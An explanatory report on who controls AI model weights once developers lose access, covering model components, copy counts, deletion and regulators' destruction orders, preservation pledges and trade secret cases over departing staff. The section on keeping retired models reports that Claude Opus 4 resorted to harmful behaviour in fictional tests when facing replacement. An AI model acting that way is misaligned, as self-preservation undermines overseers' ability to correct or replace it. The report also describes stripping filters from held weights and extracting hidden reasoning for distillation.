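# Who controls a trained AI model after its creators lose access to it

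## What a trained model consists of and what it means to control it

A trained AI model is a set of computer files. The largest hold the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Smaller files hold the code and settings needed to run it. Anyone who can read the files can copy them, and the copy works as well as the original. The model's creators may later resign, sell the company, go bankrupt, publish the files or have them stolen, and someone may still have a working model afterward.

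Whoever has a working copy of a model's files and a computer powerful enough to run it has practical control over what that copy does. Someone else may legally own the model and be liable for harm it causes, but may have no way to access the copy or even learn that it exists.

### The parts of a model

Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, generate text one short piece, or token, at a time. A tokenizer splits the user's text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The architecture, or network design, specifies what arithmetic to do on those numbers and in what order, and the weights are the values used in that arithmetic. Inference code runs the arithmetic on the hardware to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

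Of a model's components, the weights cost by far the most to produce, but they are useless by themselves. An appendix to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists what each component allows a holder to do, and the entry for trained weights begins "Alone, nothing". Anyone who also has the architecture can run the model, or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of data), with very little computing power. The need for both gives a developer only limited protection. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND judged the architecture harder to secure than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise and many more people need to know it. RAND added that a thief might also infer it from the weights. A weight file typically stores its numbers in labelled blocks, and the count and dimensions of the blocks reveal much of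 the design.

A working copy of a model consists of weights, architecture, a tokenizer and inference code. The tokenizer is a small file, but it is essential because training ties the weights to one numbering of tokens, and the model produces gibberish under any other. Inference code is easier to replace. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting known as the Columbia Convening, treats it as a separate layer from tokenizers and training code, and names several open-source packages that help with inference, including vLLM. Neither a tokenizer nor an inference package is useful without the weights.

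Other parts are used in training a model. Someone with the training code can rebuild the architecture and, given the data, repeat the training from raw text to finished weights. Training data on its own shows what the model learned from. RAND pointed out that developers have less exclusive control over this data because they often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. The optimizer state consists of running averages that the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps for each weight (Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two). Someone with the optimizer state, the weights and the training set-up can resume an interrupted run where it stopped. Without the optimizer state, they can still run the model or train it further with a fresh optimizer. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for judging how complete a public release is, asks developers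 to publish the final optimizer state alongside the weights.

A holder with code and data but no weights must still pay to train the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million buys more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Those figures date from 2024, and the advantage of holding an old set of weights shrinks with time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace held and computing prices stayed constant, a training run that cost $78 million would cost roughly $3.5 million three years later. The paper also distinguishes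 a weight file, which gives its holder a capability to use at once, from the know-how of building models. Know-how helps only a holder with computing power, data and engineers, but it can remain useful for later models.

The last part is the system prompt, plain text that an operator places before every conversation to set the model's role, tone and limits. Anyone can paste the same text in front of a different model, and someone who holds the weights can rewrite it or leave it out. They can also remove the filters that many developers put around a model to block harmful requests and answers. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call such filters trivial to disable for a user who has the model itself. Part of what a customer experiences as a model's good behaviour therefore sits outside the weights and is not transferred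 with them.

### Five powers

A developer that keeps a model on its own machines can run it, change it, stop it, exclude others from it and see how people use it. Anyone with a working copy can run and change that copy. Stopping the model everywhere, excluding others from it and seeing how people use it depend on there being no other copies, or at least on knowing where they are.

The table shows who holds each power in four situations, ignoring technical locks and contract or licence restrictions. An API (application programming interface) lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's machines and receive its answers without getting the files.

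| Power | Served through an API | Installed at a customer | Published as open weights | Stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run it | Developer; customers by request only | Developer and customer | Anyone with the hardware | Developer and thief |
| Change it | Developer | Each, in its own copy | Anyone, in their own copy | Each, in its own copy |
| Stop it | Developer | Each, for its own copy | Nobody, beyond their own copy | Each, for its own copy |
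| Exclude others | Developer | Both, if both guard their copies | Nobody | Neither, once the other passes the files on |
| See its use | Developer | Each, for its own copy | Each holder, for their own copy | Each, for its own copy |

Casper and colleagues describe two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on machines it controlled. Outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. At the time of writing, Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If evaluators found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work. The *International AI Safety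 Report 2026* (2026) states that, for open releases in general, nobody can recall the weights, and anyone can study, modify and share them on their own computers.

An operator that serves a model through an API can check who its customers are and look for misuse in their requests. A developer that releases the weights loses this view of how the model is used. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and reported jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It obtained documents and briefings from companies including Airbnb and DoorDash but still found much of the use hard to track. A firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and the committee thought the results far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. The committee wants to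 reduce reliance on Chinese models, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. But Casper and colleagues, who also describe the benefits of open release in detail, report the same difficulty.

Theft seems much like publication on a smaller scale. A thief who wants an advantage has the same reason as the developer to keep the files from everyone else, so the two of them may remain the only holders for a long time. If the thief posts the model online, the "open weights" column immediately applies instead of the "Stolen" column.

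The API column overstates the developer's control in one respect. Customers never get the model's files, but they can use its answers to train another model. This is called distillation, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the result as a second model with similar capabilities but without the original's safeguards. The most useful material for distillation is the model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates before an answer. In an internal test with automated attackers, OpenAI recorded an average success rate of 54.0% at extracting that reasoning from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% from GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The test covered only the reasoning, and every paying customer still receives ordinary answers. A distilled model has different weights, so the developer can still be the only one with the original files after someone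 else has a model with similar capabilities.

### How long a copy takes

Weight files are large by household standards and modest by those of a data centre. The time to move one is

time = (number of weights × bits per weight) ÷ line speed in bits per second.

A model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, fills 140 gigabytes when each weight takes 2 bytes (16 bits). That is 1,120 gigabits, so a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second can transfer the model in just under 19 minutes. Quantization shrinks the model by rounding each weight so that it takes fewer bits, which usually reduces quality somewhat. At 4 bits per weight, the same model fills 35 gigabytes, transfers over the same connection in under five minutes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

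RAND expected the largest models to be easier to defend because frontier models, the most capable of their day, take up terabytes. Their size protects them only if someone is monitoring the network. Transferring two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, which gives that person a fair chance to notice, but only 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

Monitoring matters more for a model than for most valuable things because copying a model leaves the original in place. The service keeps running, and the only traces are entries in access logs and an increase in network traffic, if anyone recorded them. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both leaks were discovered because copies appeared in public.

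A thief who keeps quiet provides no such evidence, so the small number of known thefts is hard to interpret. Alper reported for Reuters in 2026, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, had just asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors, but even complete answers would cover only the attempts the companies noticed.

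### Access, exclusivity and authority

A developer can "lose" a model in several senses, and they have different consequences.

A model's creators lose access when they can no longer reach a working copy. For example, a start-up might keep its only copy in a rented cloud account and stop paying, and the cloud company might then close the account and wipe the storage. If no one else has a copy, the model is gone. If a former partner kept one, that partner may still be able to run the model after the start-up has lost access.

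A developer loses exclusivity over a model when someone else gets a working copy. This happened to Meta in March 2023, when its LLaMA model appeared online, although Meta's researchers still had every file.

Authority is the recognised right to decide what happens to the model, and it can pass to someone else without the files moving. Suppose a company sells its model under a contract that gives the buyer the sole right to use it, but a founder still has a copy on a drive at home. The founder can still run the model, though only the buyer has the right to. If the files the buyer received lack the tokenizer, the buyer cannot run the model despite having that right.

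A developer that publishes open weights deliberately gives up exclusivity, but may try to keep some authority through a licence. Many developers have used software licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow nearly anything. *The Model Openness Framework* recommends an open data licence instead, because weights are data and not software. The House Homeland Security Committee describes newer licences on Chinese models that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such a term can work against a company that the developer can find and sue, provided the developer can also show whose model the company is running.

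## What remains when a project ends: checkpoints, backups, archives and deletion

A company that retires a model stops offering it to customers but usually keeps the files. The number of copies it has by then depends on choices its engineers made months or years earlier, mostly to avoid losing work and rarely with any thought of who might hold the model later.

### Counting the copies

Training a hypothetical language model with 70 billion weights takes thousands of processors several weeks, and some of them will fail during that time. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model. To avoid starting over after each failure, the training software saves the model's state at regular intervals in a file or set of files called a checkpoint. A checkpoint meant for resuming training contains the optimizer state as well as the weights.

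In a common set-up with the Adam optimizer, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per weight. Two bytes hold the rounded value that the processors use in most of their arithmetic, four hold a more precise version of the same weight, and four go to each of Adam's two running averages. For the example model,

70 billion weights × 14 bytes per weight = 980 gigabytes.

Running the model requires only the 2-byte values, which take up 140 gigabytes, a seventh of the file. A team that keeps ten checkpoints and stores each in two regions (data centres far enough apart that one fire won't destroy both) has twenty full copies, or 19.6 terabytes, before making any backups.

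Once training ends, more people need the model. Evaluation teams get copies to test. Engineers compress the weights to 8 bits each and load the smaller file onto every machine that serves customers. Backup software copies everything on the disks it covers, including models. The table illustrates the example with made-up but plausible numbers.

| Where the copies are | Copies | Size of each | Total |
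|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training checkpoints, in two regions | 20 | 980 GB | 19.6 TB |
| Backup of one region's checkpoints | 10 | 980 GB | 9.8 TB |
| Uncompressed weights with three evaluation teams | 3 | 140 GB | 0.42 TB |
| Compressed master file, one per region | 2 | 70 GB | 0.14 TB |
| Compressed file on 40 serving machines | 40 | 70 GB | 2.8 TB |
| All | 75 | | 32.8 TB |

These 75 files are not equally useful to someone who obtains them. A checkpoint from the first days of training is a poor model, but the last one before training ends may be nearly as good as the finished product. Most checkpoints also predate the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so someone who takes one of those doesn't have to undo that training. A company that lists only the released version in its inventory will overlook these checkpoints.

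Storage is so cheap that nobody has much reason to delete copies unless the developer has a rule limiting their number. At an illustrative price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing all 75 copies costs about $655 a month, which is trivial compared with the cost of the training run.

### What happens after someone presses delete

On an ordinary disk, deleting a file removes its entry from the disk's index and marks the space as free. The data stays until the system overwrites it. Many cloud services add soft deletion, which hides the file but lets the customer restore it for a set period. A snapshot records the state of a whole disk at one moment, so a file deleted today is still in yesterday's snapshot. Backups have their own retention periods, and some are on tapes in a vault, which nobody can erase remotely.

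A deleted model can remain recoverable for years. Suppose the company deletes its model on 1 March 2027. Soft deletion lets an administrator restore the files for 30 days, until 31 March. The latest monthly snapshot, taken on 28 February, is kept for one year, so it preserves the model until February 2028. If the company keeps its yearly tape from December 2026 for seven years, the last scheduled copy lasts until December 2033. Until then, anyone with access to the vault, including a buyer of the company, could recover the model.

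*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the standard American guidance on wiping storage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it as SP 800-88 Revision 2, which replaced a 2014 version. It distinguishes three methods, which Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88* summarises. "Clear" means overwriting the storage that a user can reach, which protects against casual recovery. "Purge" means using stronger techniques that also prevent recovery in a laboratory. "Destroy" means shredding or burning the device.

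One purge technique, cryptographic erase, suits large models especially well. Encryption scrambles a file with a key, which is typically a random number 32 bytes long. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell 980 gigabytes of encrypted weights from noise. If the company encrypted every copy under one key before writing it to storage, it can make all of them unreadable by erasing those 32 bytes, and this works on the snapshots and the tapes in the vault too. (Larger systems use many keys and lock them with a master key, which is then the one to erase.)

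With cryptographic erase, a company has to find every copy of the key instead of every copy of the model. Companies back up their keys, because losing one by accident would destroy the data. The method also does nothing about a copy that an evaluation team decrypted and saved as a plain file. The new edition of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* includes guidelines for wiping keys and clarifies when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages (NIST, 2025). This matters to a developer that rents cloud storage, since it may not handle the disks or run the key service. NIST's bulletin on the guidelines adds that the edition addresses how far to trust a vendor's implementation of the wiping techniques. It also describes a shift from hands-on decisions about devices to a programme for the whole organisation. Such a programme can include an inventory of devices, without which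 the company in the example might wipe 74 copies correctly and miss one.

### Certifying deletion and proving it

A company that has followed the guidance can truthfully certify that it wiped every copy it knows of, but it can't prove that no other copy exists. To do that, an inspector would have to search every disk, tape and memory stick that a copy might have reached, including those of former staff. Access logs narrow the search, but they cover only the systems that recorded them. If an evaluator copied the file to a laptop and later from the laptop to a drive, the developer's logs would show at most the first transfer.

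In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described "proofs of secure erasure", a way to verify that a small device with a fixed amount of memory has erased its data. An inspector sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold, then checks that the device has stored all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so the device can pass only by overwriting everything it held before. The inspector still can't tell whether someone had already copied the old data elsewhere.

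For that reason, regulators who want a model deleted rely on a sworn statement backed by penalties. The person who signs it has a strong reason to search properly, and the regulator has someone to prosecute if a copy turns up later, though a forgotten or hidden copy may still exist.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered several companies to delete models they built with unlawfully collected data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. According to *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a history by the law firm Mintz, the FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had illegally collected data from Facebook users. Mintz cites commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's reasoning that a company shouldn't profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm it develops with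 that data. In earlier privacy cases, Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both kept the algorithms, according to JOLT Digest.

The 2021 order against Everalbum set the pattern for later ones. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete all "Affected Work Product", defined as any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users, so Everalbum couldn't keep a model by showing that Ever photos made up only a small share of its training data. The company also had to delete photos from people who had deactivated their accounts, and face embeddings (lists of numbers that describe a face) made without the user's consent.

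An exception let Everalbum keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. The company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and delete the material within 30 days after the requirement ended. A lawsuit can therefore delay a model's deletion for as long as the case lasts.

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and file a compliance report a year later. The public would normally have needed a freedom-of-information request to see that report. After the World Privacy Forum objected, the FTC promised in May 2021 to publish it, according to the group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. By the time the report was due, Everalbum had renamed itself Paravision. The company addressed deletion in one sentence, saying that it had submitted the required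 statements on time. It didn't say how many models there were, where it had stored them or how it wiped them.

The report shows only that a company swore it had destroyed its algorithms, though Mintz treats it as showing that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The order let the FTC check by demanding records within ten days and interviewing willing employees, but it is unclear whether the FTC did either. In a 2022 radio interview, Marketplace's *What does it mean to “destroy” an algorithm?*, the technology reporter Kate Kaye said that outsiders don't really know how the FTC enforces such orders, beyond the compliance reports.

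The order also bound Everalbum's successors and anyone who had notice of the order and acted together with the company. A buyer of the business would have inherited the duty to delete. The order probably would not have bound a former employee who had an old copy at home, acted alone and was unaware of the order.

Paravision stayed in business. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company had told the FTC the data and algorithms were already gone. Paravision's compliance report states that the products it sells were not trained on Ever data. Deletion removes a set of weights but leaves the know-how, and Kaye saw no obstacle in principle to a company building a similar system again with data it obtained fairly.

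In 2022 the FTC used nearly the same terms against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. They ran a weight-loss app that, according to the government, collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million. A federal court approved the order on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, quotes the deletion clause. The clause again gave the companies 90 days, covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data and required a sworn statement. The FTC included similar terms in its settlements with the education company Edmodo and, in December 2023, with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

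In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, or PIPC (2025), ordered Alipay to destroy a model that predicted, for Apple's App Store, whether a customer would have enough money to pay. Alipay had built and updated the model with data on about 40 million Kakao Pay users, which the payment company had sent without their consent. The PIPC also fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million). The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, writing in IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, contrasted the order to destroy the model with practice in Europe, where authorities had so far concentrated on the underlying data. Kakao Pay challenged its own sanctions and lost in a Seoul court in June 2026, Edaily reported, but that case didn't test the order against Alipay.

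American policy has since moved away from requiring deletion. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition. The settlement required no deletion. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) quoted commissioner Mark Meador as saying the same day that people view the deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", although he kept all options open.

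The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but the company certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the data, including 3 million photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Nine days later, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. It didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. The models could have been in use for more than a decade. The public evidence that they were deleted is Clarifai's message to Trahan's office, which is weaker than the sworn statement the FTC had required from Everalbum.

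### Why withdrawing a dataset is not enough

The FTC's orders cover models as well as data because deleting the data doesn't change a model already trained on it. Withdrawing a dataset can achieve little by itself, as the image dataset LAION-5B shows. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022 as a list of more than 5 billion web links to images, with captions. Developers downloaded the list, fetched the images and trained models on them, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely copied image generator.

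In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of links to images, included more than 3,000 links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION took the dataset offline that month. This stopped new downloads from LAION, but people who already had the list or the images kept them, and models trained on the dataset worked as before. In August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed. It suggested that people with older versions delete whatever was missing from the new one, but it could not make them do so. Deleting that material would also not change any model already trained on it, which would have to be retrained.

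Data protection law may apply directly to some of those models. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reviewed ten large developers in 2026. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* explains that, in the regulator's view, a model may itself fall under the law if someone could extract personal data from it or use it to single out a person. The regulator also expects developers to let people exercise their right to have data erased, and does not accept technical complexity as an excuse. Under this view, a developer that has deleted all its training data could still have to erase someone's data, because the model still contains the information.

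### Keeping retired models on purpose

Some developers have promised to keep their old models rather than delete them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gives four reasons for retiring models more gently. Some users stay attached to a particular model even after a more capable one appears. Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 resorted to harmful behaviour when it faced replacement and had no other way to object, and the company hopes that gentler retirement will make such behaviour less likely. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences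 that matter morally.

The research reason supports storage most directly, since nobody can run new tests on a model that no longer exists. Users benefit only if someone runs the stored model, which costs more than storing it. Anthropic states that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. So far it has kept one model available after retiring it. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic declines to promise the same for every future model.

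The pledge would also end if Anthropic closed, when custody of the weights would be most uncertain. Creditors and buyers would argue over them along with the company's other assets. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz approved of the commitment but noticed this gap, and proposed arranging for others to take over the weights until it is safe to release them.

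Other laboratories have said less. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for future historians. He did not say for how long, and he made no promise about other models. Elon Musk's company xAI instead published the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5, in August 2025. Publication allows a model to remain available after its developer is gone, but the developer gives up control over who uses it.

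Archived models have practical uses. If a customer sues over something a retired model did, experts need its weights to test the claim. A developer that finds a fault in a new version can go back to the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. An old model may also help show that a competitor's model was derived from it.

The main danger with leftover copies is theft. For most models this danger shrinks with time, because training an equally good model keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a thief could probably download something better for free. Models with a dangerous ability that developers have kept out of public releases are an exception, because free alternatives may take much longer to appear. Versions without safety training are another, because they are worth more to a criminal than the product customers saw.

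This is a reason to keep very little and to store it carefully. The company in the example could preserve the final released weights with their tokenizer and code, encrypt them, store them in two places and wipe everything else. That would cut 75 copies to two and remove the checkpoints that never learned to refuse. It would also make the archive easy to delete, since destroying the key would make both copies unreadable. But the key needs a custodian who will still be there in ten years. If the only two people who can reach it leave the company without handing it over, the company will have accidentally made its own archive unreadable.

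## What leaves with departing staff: code, files and know-how

An engineer who resigns from an AI company may have copies of its files on her own devices and a login that still works. Her employer can close the login and may be able to get the files back, sometimes through a court order, but it can't remove her knowledge of how her team built its models.

### Files, logins and memory

Source code is much smaller than model weights. A code base that took hundreds of engineers years to write may fill only a few gigabytes, which a home connection can upload in about an hour. An employer can limit who may download the code, record each transfer and review a departing engineer's recent downloads before her last day. It can also collect her laptop and ask her to sign a statement that she has kept nothing. Once a copy is on a private drive, the employer needs her cooperation or a court order to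 remove it.

An employer can close leftover access without anyone's help, but disabling the main login is often not enough. Suppose a company disables an engineer's account on the day she leaves. A year earlier, she created a token, a long random password that lets a program log in without a person, so that a script could fetch checkpoints from cloud storage. The storage service doesn't check whether her account is still active, so the token still works. So does the password her team shares for an outside service that records training runs. To shut her out, the company has to cancel the token and change the password, which requires a list of everything she could reach. Tokens that expire after a day limit the damage if the list is incomplete.

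A departure can also lock out the people who stay. In a small start-up, the cloud account that holds the model may be registered to a founder's personal email address. If he leaves after a quarrel, he may still be able to run, change or delete the model while his former colleagues can't access it.

An employer has weaker tools for controlling what people remember. A confidentiality agreement can forbid an engineer to disclose particular secrets, but not to use the general skill she gained at work. Better pay may persuade her to stay. The company can also divide its work so that few people know all of it, but this slows research.

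### What trade secret law covers

When departing staff take files or secrets, American companies usually sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and often under a similar state law. The company must first show that it had a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. Private weights, training code and a recipe for mixing data can all qualify. So can a record of failed experiments, since a competitor would save money by not repeating them. Textbook methods and anything the company has published don't qualify. The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't claim the weights as a secret, but the code it used to train them may still be one.

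The company must also have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. Judges consider confidentiality agreements, passwords, limits on who could open the files and what the company did when people left, but they don't expect perfect security. A firm that let every contractor download its code and never cancelled a login might lose its protection, so defendants have good reason to look for such lapses.

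Next, the company has to prove misappropriation, meaning that the defendant acquired the secret by improper means, disclosed it or used it. Improper means include theft, bribery, deception and breach of a duty of secrecy. Congress excluded reverse engineering and independent discovery, so a competitor may take apart a lawfully bought product to learn how it works.

An employee who copies code to a private account against company rules may already have acquired it improperly, even if she never opens it again. To win against her next employer, the first company must show that the new employer itself obtained or used the secret, or is responsible for what she did with it. The fact that she has an old file at home does not by itself make the new employer liable for misappropriation.

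If the company wins, a judge can bar the defendant from using or disclosing the secret, and order the defendant to return or delete files and allow devices to be inspected. The company can recover its own losses and the defendant's gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. For wilful and malicious theft, the judge may add up to twice that amount. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can have officers seize files before the defendant learns of the case.

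Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. Theft of a trade secret carries up to 10 years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to 15, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

### Why courts rarely block the new job

Many of the largest American AI companies are in California, where an employer generally can't stop an engineer from joining a competitor. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids non-compete clauses, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the ban has applied no matter where the employee signed the contract. California courts also reject "inevitable disclosure", a theory that lets judges in some other states stop an employee from taking a job they could hardly do without using a former employer's secrets.

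The federal act has a similar limit. A judge may not prevent someone from taking a job, and may attach conditions to it only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because the person knows valuable information. A company that wants a strong order therefore needs evidence about files, devices or messages, which it usually won't have if an engineer leaves with only her memory.

### xAI's cases against Li and OpenAI

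In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. According to xAI, Li had uploaded its whole code base to a personal cloud account and accepted a job at OpenAI. The following month, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. She based the order on evidence about files and left him free to do other work. But OpenAI has little work outside generative AI, so the order could in practice keep him from the job for a while.

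xAI also sued OpenAI that September, alleging a campaign to poach its staff and, through them, its secrets. Judge Lin dismissed that case on 24 February 2026. xAI had described the conduct of eight former employees who left for OpenAI, as Mealey's' *Judge Dismisses xAI’s Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) reports, but no misconduct by OpenAI. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," the judge wrote, in a passage that appears in Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). Even if some of the eight had taken files, their possession of them didn't show that OpenAI had encouraged the theft, received the files or used them.

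She allowed xAI to file a new complaint, which centred on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. She dismissed it on 15 June, reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she didn't allow another attempt, which she thought would be "futile".

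Both rulings came before the companies had to exchange evidence. The judge decided only that xAI's allegations, even if true, wouldn't amount to a case against OpenAI. She made no finding about what is on OpenAI's computers, where any proof of use would probably be. xAI couldn't look for that proof without first alleging facts that made such use plausible.

### The criminal case against Linwei Ding

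Linwei Ding worked on the software for Google's AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said that between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. The files described designs for chips and networking equipment, and software that makes thousands of chips work together to train large models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left. He therefore still had his job and his access seven months after the last upload.

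While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. In one document, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Because this document connected the files to a plan, prosecutors had less difficulty than xAI did.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that China's government would benefit. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay Google more than $189,000. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge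 considered too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". On 20 August he had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has sanctioned his business network.

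Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, took a trade secret from the company's self-driving car project and later ran similar work at Uber. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced*, called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

### Apple's case against OpenAI

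Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026 over consumer hardware secrets. The case doesn't concern AI models, but it illustrates the risk of former employees keeping access to company files. The defendants include Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who became OpenAI's hardware chief, and Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer. Apple alleges that Liu kept a company laptop after he left and exploited a flaw in Apple's network to download confidential files, according to IANS's *OpenAI Files Counterclaims Against Apple In Hardware Secrets Case* (2026). OpenAI and both men deny wrongdoing.

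OpenAI says that Apple's own employees had asked Liu to help them find material for their work, and that Apple's poor account management had left former staff with access, according to Freedom Bunker's *Judge “Highly Likely” To Grant Apple Injunction As OpenAI Fires Back* (2026). By either company's account, a former engineer could still reach Apple's files. OpenAI also objects that Apple's case relies on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he resigned.

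Apple got further than xAI because it could point to specific devices and messages. Its forensic expert concluded that Liu used a file of Apple secrets in March 2026, which OpenAI's expert disputes, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026). On 13 October Judge Edward Davila, worried that evidence might disappear, ordered OpenAI to hand over some of it early. TuttoTech's *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026) lists forensic images (exact copies of a device's storage), interview guides for candidates from Apple, and Liu's chats with a colleague. He refused early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, so Apple could examine how information might have reached OpenAI before seeing what OpenAI had built.

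The next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* explains that the judge can enforce this agreement. OpenAI agreed voluntarily and without admitting anything, although Apple later said that the court had "ordered" it to stop using Apple's information. The agreement also fits California's approach, since it restricts the use of information but leaves the more than 400 former Apple staff at OpenAI in their jobs.

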